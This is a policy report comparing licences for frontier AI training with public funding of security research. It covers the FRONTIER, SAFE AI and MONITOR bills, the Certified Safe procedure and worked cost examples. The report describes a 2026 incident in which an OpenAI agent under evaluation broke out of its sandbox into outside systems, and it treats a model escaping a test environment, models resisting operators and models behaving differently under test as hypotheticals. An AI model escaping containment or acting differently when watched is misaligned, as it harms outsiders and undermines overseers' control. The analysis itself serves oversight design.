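# Licensing frontier AI training and paying for security research as policy instruments

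## What training licences and research incentives are

Governments can try to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer by requiring training licences, offering research incentives, or both. Under a licensing requirement, a company may not begin a risky training run (the computation that turns data into a working model) until a public body has approved it. Research incentives are public money for work on making the run and the resulting model safe, and on their own they leave the company free to proceed without approval. Licensing may delay a run that would have harmed nobody, while incentives may fund excellent research that a developer in a hurry never uses.

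Both instruments concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines them more narrowly, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition needs to cover potential abilities because a rule about training has to apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too loose for a statute. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold instead, which is an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, written as a power of ten such as 10^26) above which a legal duty applies.

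### From chips to release

A developer first assembles thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, either its own or a cloud company's. The model starts as a set of random numbers with no abilities. In pretraining, software runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the numbers again. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

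*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) calls everything after training "deployment", but it helps to split that stage into internal deployment and release. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including for AI research, before or without public release. A developer can release a model through a website or programming interface, which keeps the weights private, or by publishing the weights, after which anyone can copy and modify the model and nobody can recall it.

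Theft becomes a risk as soon as a developer has weights worth stealing. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing a frontier system trained on a poorly secured computing cluster. Theft is attractive because it avoids the cost of training. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, and the cost of running a finished one at a tiny fraction of that. They also report that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMa model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and that users had posted them on several websites within a week. That was a leak from a limited distribution rather than a break-in, but it suggests how quickly copied weights can spread.

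Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation used two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, to break out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The episode is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, so the episode is weak evidence about how a product with safeguards would behave.

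Internal deployment raises the same worry over a longer period. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some models may never go on general sale because the developer would rather use them to produce intellectual property and sell that. Release then lets more people misuse a model. Its abilities also change as users find better ways of prompting it, connect it to new tools or train it further on their own data, so a test that was accurate on release day can be wrong a year later.

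A training licence comes early enough to prevent theft and accidents in testing, but the official can judge only the developer's plans, security and record because there is no model yet. A release licence lets the official test a finished model, but it comes too late to prevent anything that has already happened inside the company. Smith proposes a partial solution, a release licence that depends on how safely the developer trained the model. The threat of refusal would encourage care during training, though it could not recover stolen weights. Another possibility is a checkpoint before internal deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would have government evaluators test models at that point.

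### Three failures that justify intervention

Developers have their own reasons to avoid disaster, so government intervention needs a justification. In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators must be clear about which harm or market failure they mean to correct. Three such failures are relevant here.

Much of the damage from a frontier model would fall on outsiders, which economists call an externality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $50 billion expects a profit of $1 billion from a training run that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, which is less than the profit it expects. Society would be better off without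 the run unless users gain more than $4 billion beyond what they pay. A licence addresses this problem by making precautions a condition of going ahead. Research incentives address the opposite problem, where the benefits fall on outsiders. A safety method, once published, helps every developer and the public, so the firm that pays for the research collects only part of the benefit and will do too little of it.

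Developers also know more than the public about what their models can do. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same team as the law review article, describes a situation in which a few self-interested private actors know the risks and legislators depend on them for expertise. A licensing agency can demand test results and security plans before granting a licence. Research funding can produce better tests and train independent testers, but a grant to a university does not oblige any company to give them access. But some dangerous capabilities surprise the developer as well, and only research can uncover these, because an agency cannot demand information that nobody has yet.

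Competition also penalises firms that take precautions. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and urged other companies to take similar steps (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A firm that delays alone loses time while its rivals carry on. A licence imposes the delay on every developer within the government's reach, though not on those outside it. Research funding can make precautions cheaper or quicker, but it is a much weaker instrument for this problem because it cannot restore the time a firm has lost.

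### A licence and its neighbours

A licence permits something the law otherwise prohibits, and an official reviews the case before granting it. A training licence covers the start of a training run, and a release licence covers making a trained model available. Both are unrelated to the copyright licences under which companies distribute software. Either can apply to a particular project or to a whole company. In Smith's sketch, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model in one of them and another before offering the model to customers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a training licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run.

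Several other instruments come up in the same debates.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What it means for a planned training run |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give a government office details of its models | The run can start once the developer has filed |
| Disclosure | Publish information about its models and safety practices | The run can start; the public can read and object |
| Audit | Let an independent body check its practices against a standard | The run can start, unless another rule makes a pass compulsory |
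| Liability | Compensate people whom its model harms | The run can start; the prospect of paying encourages care |
| Training licence | Apply, meet the conditions and wait | The run cannot start until an official agrees |
| Ban | Refrain | The run cannot start, and there is nobody to ask |

These categories overlap. Guha and colleagues point to pesticide "registration" in the United States, which is effectively a licence because the Environmental Protection Agency grants it only after weighing a product's costs and benefits. A disclosure duty can also be so expensive to meet that it acts as a licence, or even a ban, for all but the largest firms. Checking whether work must stop until an official agrees is a safer way to identify a licence than relying on a law's title.

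The word "licence" can also refer to permission to assess AI developers rather than to train models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the House introduced in July 2026, an official would license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers' safety practices (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The developers themselves would not need a licence under the bill.

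State laws so far use the milder instruments in the table. California and New York have disclosure rules that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules.

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a licence to train a frontier model. The Hoover Institution notes that President Trump's June executive order on voluntary model review rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing. Several proposals in Congress would create a licence or something close to one, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

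### Paying for effort or paying for results

Research incentives come in two forms. Push incentives, such as grants and tax credits, pay for research effort whatever the result. Pull incentives, such as prizes and bug bounties, pay only for results. A bug bounty rewards anyone who reports a software flaw. An advance market commitment, another pull incentive, is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a stated specification.

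An agency might want hardware that keeps model weights secret even from someone with access to the data centre. It could offer push money, such as $10 million to each of three laboratories, and accept that all three may fail. Or it could offer pull money by promising to buy 10,000 units of any device that withstands six months of attack by hired experts, and spend nothing on purchases if no device does. Push money puts the risk of failure on the taxpayer and requires officials to pick promising people. Pull money moves that risk to the researchers, which excludes those who cannot finance years of work themselves, and it requires a specification that nobody can satisfy by a trick. Someone could conceivably write such a specification for a secure device. Writing one for "a model that will not deceive its operators" is much harder, because a model may behave differently under test than in use.

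Governments can create incentives in other ways. Anderljung and colleagues mention computing resources for academic researchers and stricter requirements in public purchasing. The purchasing requirements work rather like a pull incentive because only suppliers that meet them get the contract. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations cover the cost of complying with a licence, so governments can combine licensing with payments.

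Security research has three meanings in this debate, and this report covers all of them. It can mean protecting model weights from theft, preventing the misuse of models and the loss of human control over them (which many writers would call safety research), or finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software that AI could exploit. The case for public money differs among them. A developer already has a commercial reason to guard its weights, but a weaker one than society has, because a thief might use the model against other people. Research on misuse and control helps the developers that adopt it. Fixing ordinary software protects people even against a model that a foreign company trained or a criminal stole, which no domestic licence can do. The White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate work on flaws that AI discovers.

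### How to compare the instruments

Guha and colleagues judge proposals by whether compliance would reduce the harm they target at a feasible cost, whether the technical means exist, and whether a government body could do the work. They don't consider whether Congress would pass the law. Four similar tests can be used to compare licences with payments.

Judging whether a policy reduces risk requires comparing it with what would happen otherwise. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2023 that chatbots had pointed students towards pandemic pathogens, Guha and colleagues browsed Wikipedia and found much the same information. This method is still valid even though that result is dated, because models have become far more capable since. For payments, the test is whether the money funds research that companies would not have done anyway, and whether developers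 then use it.

A licensing agency would need experts in machine learning, who Smith notes work mostly in industry and universities. He also ranks speed above every other quality a regulator needs. The United States already has some capacity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has agreements with five companies to evaluate models before release. But testing by agreement is easier than refusing a licence and defending the refusal in court. A funding agency also needs experts, to choose projects or write the terms of a prize.

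Even a well-staffed office can do little to enforce licensing if a developer can train a model unnoticed, split a training run to stay below a threshold, or move abroad. Enforcement is less of a problem for research payments, but the funder must still check that the work took place and that a claimed result is real.

Anderljung and colleagues favour considering licences but worry that rules could burden research on reliability and safety, and so worsen the problem they are meant to address. Stanford HAI adds that a licensing scheme could burden organisations with few resources the most and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. Those companies would also have the most to gain from regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Research funding burdens newcomers less, but experienced AI security researchers are few. If their number cannot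 grow quickly, a large new fund may mostly raise their salaries and move them between employers.

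## Proposals and bills for licensing frontier training

Licensing entered the American debate on AI in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Neither proposal described how officials would decide applications.

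Anderljung and colleagues argued the same summer that governments should consider licensing the development of frontier models as well as their deployment, which would extend the rules to model theft and internal use.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned these suggestions into a procedure. It examines approval regulation, in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until experiments satisfy a regulator that it is safe. The United States already regulates new drugs and new types of aircraft this way. The approach looks reasonable for frontier AI because developers all follow similar steps, and because so few can afford to build a dangerous model that the regulator would have few applicants to review.

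### A procedure borrowed from aircraft

When a manufacturer designs a new airliner, it agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a list of requirements and on how it will show that it meets each one. It then runs the tests while the agency checks them. *Certified Safe* adapts this process to AI and starts it earlier, before the product exists.

The developer applies for a Training Authorization for any model whose planned training compute exceeds some large threshold. The application includes details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will progress during the run. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place, but at this stage it has to take the capability estimate largely on trust.

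Training then begins under monitoring. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, known as checkpoints, and a tester can measure what each one can do. If the checkpoints improve roughly as the developer forecast, the regulator has some reason to believe the forecast for the rest of the run. A sudden jump is a warning that nobody involved understands the run very well. *Certified Safe* recommends checkpoint estimates for any system of AI regulation, with or without licences. But a checkpoint saved during pretraining has not been through reinforcement learning, so a simple test may understate what the finished model will do, and a better test requires giving the checkpoint extra training first.

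While the training run is under way, the regulator also sets out a Certification Basis, a list of separate requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. For example, one requirement might be that the model must not help an amateur make a pathogen much more than a search engine would. To test this, the developer might give 100 biology graduates the model and another 100 a search engine, then have experts grade their plans without knowing who had which. Settling the experiments in advance stops the developer from choosing an easier test after a bad result and the regulator from inventing a harder one after a good result.

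After training, the developer performs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and compares the results with the list. A model that satisfies every requirement receives a deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card states the conditions of legal use, and might allow access through a website but forbid publication of the weights. The instructions state what the developer must continue to do.

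### Five difficulties and the replies to them

*Certified Safe* concedes five serious problems, one of which is that a developer with finished weights can start using them inside the company without telling anybody. As remedies, it proposes research on tracking and detecting the use of computing power, and stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers look more useful here, because employees would know which model the company was running. An outsider can notice that a data centre is busy, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are serving customers with an approved model or running an unapproved one.

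Another problem is that the list of requirements has to be specific, complete and possible to demonstrate, and these qualities conflict. A broad requirement such as "the model will not resist its operators" is close to impossible to demonstrate, while "the model refuses these 500 requests" is easy to demonstrate but covers very little. The reply is that policymakers should start specifying the requirements now, well before they are needed for a law. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that a satisfactory list exists.

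Even a good requirement needs a reliable experiment, so *Certified Safe* recommends that agencies, firms and researchers improve their evaluation methods. Compute thresholds may also cover models that are safe, and the paper calls for research on better filters. The process could also burden American developers enough to slow innovation. In response, the paper proposes research on reducing the overhead, along with strict information and personnel security at the regulator so that companies can give it access without losing trade secrets to competitors.

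Four of the seven recommendations are wholly or mainly calls for research. *Certified Safe* treats better evaluations, readiness conditions and compute tracking as urgent because a licensing system would need them on its first day. A training licence therefore depends partly on the research incentives that people often present as the alternative to it. If a government passed the licensing law before the tests were ready, officials would have to refuse everyone or approve models on weak evidence in the meantime.

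### The proposals of 2026

Congress did little with these ideas until the breach at Hugging Face. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Stronger proposals followed in the autumn.

The U.S. House's **FRONTIER Act** (2026), as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, and its duties grow with its size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of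 AI spending, also faces assessment by an independent verification organisation.

WLRN reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill does not require anyone to ask permission before starting that work. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Companies that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

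Trahan has since rewritten the bill without Obernolte's formal support. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of the new version, which would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The thresholds and deadlines given here are therefore from the July version. Hashim and colleagues rank the revision as the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

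**The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December (release carried by Targeted News Service). Maloy is a Republican, and this is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

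The draft would also give CAISI powers that are new in American bills. CAISI could require companies to specify limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and keep within them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the duties would begin only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

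The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. For systems below that threshold, the bill would create permits, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence deciding which laboratories may work on "advanced" AI. The department would define that term and adjust the definition as the technology changes (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could lose the right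 to work in the industry for ten years.

The boundary between the bill's ban and its permit system is unclear. Some existing models already exceed most people at many cognitive tasks, and a court might have to decide how many tasks and which people the ban's definition refers to. If the court read the definition broadly, the ban would cover much of what the permit system is meant to regulate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing. As Common Dreams summarises them, companies would have to assess risks before training a model or deploying it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Outside evaluators would have the same sort of access as employees. Companies would also have to meet set safety thresholds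 before advancing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The most unusual element is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the wait is meant to allow more time for safety testing and security work. A fixed wait has a clear advantage over a licence because no official needs to judge whether the model is safe. Somebody would still have to decide which models the rule covers and what counts as "building". For example, an engineer who asked the new model to fix a bug in the training code would arguably break the rule. The company could also keep using its previous model during the wait, so the rule would remove only the extra speed that the new model provides.

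Anthropic has taken some of these steps by itself. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and The National reports that it will extend its delay in training the next model if it is not satisfied by January with progress on safety or security. The company says no incident prompted the delay. These actions show that a leading developer can bear a delay of some weeks, but Anthropic chose the length and will judge the result, so they are poor evidence of how a company would behave under an imposed delay. Anthropic has also not always favoured stronger powers. In October, safety advocates complained that its leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

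The table compares the proposals. A dash means the accounts cited above give no detail, though the bill itself may well have a provision.

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | Permission needed before | Who tests | Who can refuse or halt | Penalties | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Planned compute above a large threshold | Training, internal deployment and release | The developer; the regulator verifies | The regulator | — | After groundwork on tests and compute tracking |
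| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Release | Independent verification organisations | New Commerce Department regulator | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | No separate permit, but models must meet standards before internal deployment and release | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | Civil penalties; liability for harm to third parties | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
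| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties by revenue and spending | Nothing | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Civil and criminal | Main rules within 180 days; safety frameworks and audits after a year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI, as the new department defines it | Work on advanced AI, including training | — | Secretary of the new department | Up to 20 years in prison; ten-year bans from the industry | — |
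| Amodei's outline | Powerful new models | Nothing, but a risk assessment before training and a wait before building a successor | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Government | — | — |

### Permission and the power to halt

All of these proposals would let the government stop something, but only licensing makes a company wait until an official approves. Under a power to halt, the company may carry on unless the official acts.

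Drug regulation has had versions of both a licence that lets a product go ahead once a deadline passes and a licence with no deadline. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, as *Certified Safe* recounts, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. Under such a deadline, a slow or understaffed agency ends up approving products it has not properly examined, whereas without one a slow agency ends up blocking harmless products.

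The FRONTIER Act also shifts the burden of proof from the developer, who would need evidence of safety to get a licence, to the Secretary of Commerce, who needs evidence of danger to halt a model. The company usually understands the system far better than the department does. The requirement of an "imminent" risk makes the Secretary's task harder still, although it also protects developers from a Secretary who wants to punish or favour a particular company.

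By this test, the MONITOR Act creates a release licence, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act creates a true training licence. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes a third kind, which would license the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that any AI firm valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, which would come up for renewal after ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

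Like the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act provides a power to halt. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

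The SAFE AI draft falls between a licence and a power to halt. It would in effect license internal deployment if a company had to wait for the evaluators' verdict before using a model internally. If the company could go ahead unless the Secretary objected, the draft would instead create a power to halt, backed by very good information. Amodei's outline has the same ambiguity, since somebody has to decide whether a company has met a safety threshold.

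Only one bill in Congress would clearly require permission before training. The others would allow the training run and apply, if at all, only once there is a model to test or something has gone wrong.

### One training run under each set of rules

An example makes the differences easier to see. Imagine a company that has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. On 1 March 2027 it plans to start a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, with four-fifths of them in pretraining and the rest in reinforcement learning. Its 100,000 chips together sustain 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Pretraining therefore takes

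4 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. Reinforcement learning takes another 29, so the model is ready around 24 July. The total passes 10^26 operations on about the 29th day.

Suppose every proposal became law on 1 January 2027. Suppose also that 58 days into training, a saved copy of the model proves much better at breaking into computers than the company forecast, and that in July the finished model escapes from an isolated test environment without hurting anybody.

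*Certified Safe* offers the earliest chance to stop the run. In February the regulator could refuse a Training Authorization if inspectors found the data centre easy to steal from or the capability forecast implausible. It would not yet know how well the model could hack, because the model would not exist. On day 58, when the surprising checkpoint showed that the forecast was wrong, the regulator could add requirements on hacking to the Certification Basis, or suspend the run if the statute allowed it. In July it could withhold the deployment card because the model had failed a containment test, which would make even internal use of the model illegal. All of this assumes that the regulator was ready on 1 January, which would take a lot of preparation.

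The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also require the company to apply for a permit before March. The decision would depend on how the new department defined "advanced" AI, and possibly on whether officials thought the run might end in superintelligence, which no permit could authorise. The sponsors also want to pause advanced development, so the application might stall for some time. Officials would have complete access to the data centre, which would give them a good chance of seeing the day-58 result themselves.

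The FRONTIER Act would let the run begin. The company would become a "very large" frontier developer on the first day, but the main rules would not be due until 30 June. The company would not have to publish its safety framework until January 2028, more than five months after the run had ended. The Secretary could in principle halt the run at any point, including day 58, but would first need to learn of the result and find that it created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model's skill at hacking might support that finding if weak security made theft likely. The escape in July would count as a loss of control, which companies would have to report within 72 hours once the reporting rules applied. A harmless escape would not by itself justify an order to halt the run.

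The SAFE AI Act would do little about this run. Most of its duties would start in July 2028, so the government could use only the emergency power, which would require it to show a serious and immediate danger. Most of the duties would apply to a similar run two years later. Suppose the company had agreed with CAISI to no more than triple its training compute from one model to the next, and its previous model had used 10^26 operations. A planned run of 5 × 10^26 operations would breach the limit before it started, and the plan would be sufficient evidence. If the company kept within its limits, on-site evaluators would test the finished model before anyone used it, and they would be unlikely to miss an escape from a test environment.

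Under the MONITOR Act, review would begin only when the company sought to release the model. An independent verification organisation would test it, and the regulator could then refuse to allow the release based on the hacking tests and the escape. The regulator would have better evidence than any official would have had in February. But the company could avoid the decision by keeping the model in-house and using it to build the next one.

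Amodei's outline is aimed at that situation. The company would have to write a risk assessment before March, and the government could block the model if it failed its tests. A model that passed would still have to wait until between 22 September and 22 October before it could help build a successor.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover this training run. The bill covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and the operator of a new model would have no such revenue. The run would meet the bill's $100 million test for computing cost, since the computing would cost nearly $700 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour.

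Of all the measures in the proposals, checkpoints during training offer the best compromise between acting early and acting on solid evidence. Only *Certified Safe* builds its procedure around them.

### Staff, money and expertise

The regulator would need several kinds of specialist. The process in *Certified Safe*, for instance, would presumably require people who can check a data centre's security, judge a forecast of capabilities, assess a developer's planned experiments in biology or computer security, and verify that the developer ran them honestly. Some would probably need security clearances. The regulator would also have to secure its own systems well, because it would hold the plans and test results of every leading developer.

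Licensing might require quite a small staff. If five developers each started three covered runs a year, and each run occupied eight officials for six months, the work would require 60 full-time staff. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $24 million a year. These figures are guesses and leave out the computing power for independent tests, but they suggest that recruiting the staff would be harder than funding them.

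Congress has considered sums of about the right size. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a discussion draft from Trahan and Obernolte in June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. According to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Commerce Department parts of that draft, but the July bill included no appropriation. The bill classes a developer as "very large" if it spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so $100 million is about 3 per cent of what the smallest such company spends in a year. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training one leading model in 2024 at roughly $100 million.

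The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would reduce the number of officials needed by leaving the tests to independent verification organisations, which can pay more than the civil service and grow faster. But someone still has to decide which organisations are competent. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary in charge must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods, and must revoke a verifier's licence when technology makes its methods obsolete. An official who can do that properly could probably run the tests too. The same office would have 180 days to write minimum rules for safety frameworks, rules for licensing the verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. Verifiers must also prove that they are independent of the AI industry, where most of the qualified people have worked.

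The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies, which requires more public employees but gives them much better information, including how a laboratory really works, which is hard to learn from a report. Recruiting them may take about 18 months, the length of the delay that makes the draft look slow, and a whole new department would presumably take longer. Jayapal's framework would fund its authority through charter fees, so its income would not depend on yearly decisions in Congress, though it would depend on the companies the authority supervises.

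A shortage of staff would also be expensive for developers. At $2 an hour each, the 100,000 chips in the example cost $4.8 million a day. If an understaffed office took an extra 30 days to decide on a Training Authorization and the chips stood idle, the company would lose $144 million, more than CAISI's proposed annual budget. In practice, the company would find other work for most of the chips. But developers who face a training licence would still have good reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator, and might gain from funding it through application fees.

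## How payments for security research work and what they have produced

The licensing procedure in *Certified Safe* relies on tests and monitoring tools that researchers have not yet built, so a government that wants to require licences will have to pay for research as well. It can use grants, public laboratories, tax credits, prizes, bug bounties, advance market commitments or its own purchasing. The choice determines who loses money when the work fails and how precisely the government must define success in advance.

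| Instrument | Who loses if the work fails | What the payer must specify | Security problems it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The taxpayer | A research question and a credible team | Loss of control; new methods of model testing |
| Public laboratory | The taxpayer | A field of work | Model testing that requires secrets or access to developers |
| Tax credit | Mostly the firm | Which spending counts as security research | Weight protection |
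| Prize | The researcher | A goal and a test of success | Tools that find and patch software flaws; hardware prototypes |
| Bug bounty | The researcher | What counts as a flaw, and a price for each kind | Software flaws; ways round a model's safeguards |
| Advance market commitment | The product's developer | Performance, price and quantity | Secure hardware |
| Government purchasing | The supplier | Requirements that an inspector can check | Weight protection; prompt patching by suppliers |

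### What a risky project costs

Suppose a security product, such as a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips, costs $100 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working, and the firm developing it expects no revenue except what the government offers.

A grant costs the government $100 million whatever happens, and seven times out of ten it buys nothing usable. A prize costs nothing unless the product works, but it has to be much larger. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about its average result, will enter if

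0.3 × prize ≥ $100 million,

so the prize must be about $333 million. The government's average bill is $100 million either way.

The prize has an advantage over a grant when the firm knows more than the official, because it discourages projects that insiders think are unlikely to succeed. If the firm's engineers privately put the probability of success at 0.1, the firm might still accept a grant, but it wouldn't compete for a $333 million prize because it would expect to win only $33 million on average.

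In practice $333 million would probably be too little. If development takes three years and investors want a return of 15 per cent a year, the prize has to rise to about $507 million. Competition also raises the required prize, even without counting the investors' return. If two firms each spend $100 million, have independent 0.3 chances of success, and settle a tie by coin toss, each wins with probability 0.255 and needs a prize of $392 million to break even. With a prize of only $333 million, the second firm would spend $100 million for an expected $85 million. If it does enter, the chance of getting at least one working product rises from 0.3 to 0.51.

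A tax credit of 20 per cent reduces the firm's cost to $80 million, so the firm will go ahead only if it expects a return of at least $80 million. With a 0.3 chance of success, the product would have to earn $267 million if it works. A firm with no other revenue would still refuse. A firm that expected $100 million or more would have gone ahead anyway, so the government would have given it $20 million without affecting its decision. The credit changes the decision only when the expected return is between $80 million and $100 million.

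Tax credits suit the protection of model weights better than most security problems, because developers already want to guard their weights and may need only a small extra incentive. They do little for shared software, where most of the benefit goes to other users. Officials don't have to choose projects, but they must define security research tightly enough that developers can't relabel their ordinary engineering. A start-up without profits has no tax to reduce, so it gets no immediate benefit unless the government pays the credit in cash.

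### Grants and public laboratories

Grants suit problems whose solution nobody can yet describe, such as how to tell whether a model will act against its operators. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for this kind of research. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, up to £1 million each. The UK government also invited partners to contribute cloud computing and venture capital for start-ups, which could help turn a successful project into a product.

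Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI, whose models the research is meant to make safer, contributed roughly £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about one in thirteen applications succeeded. That mildly eases the worry that new funds would just bid up the salaries of the same few specialists, although the number of people who could do the work well may be much smaller than the number who want to do it.

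The AI Security Institute also announced smaller grants in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, with 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting systems that increasingly rely on AI, such as financial markets and healthcare.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, committed a larger sum to a single idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to develop quantitative safety guarantees. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, for example, researchers would model the grid mathematically, specify precisely what must never happen, and try to prove a limit on the chance that the AI causes it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on applications.

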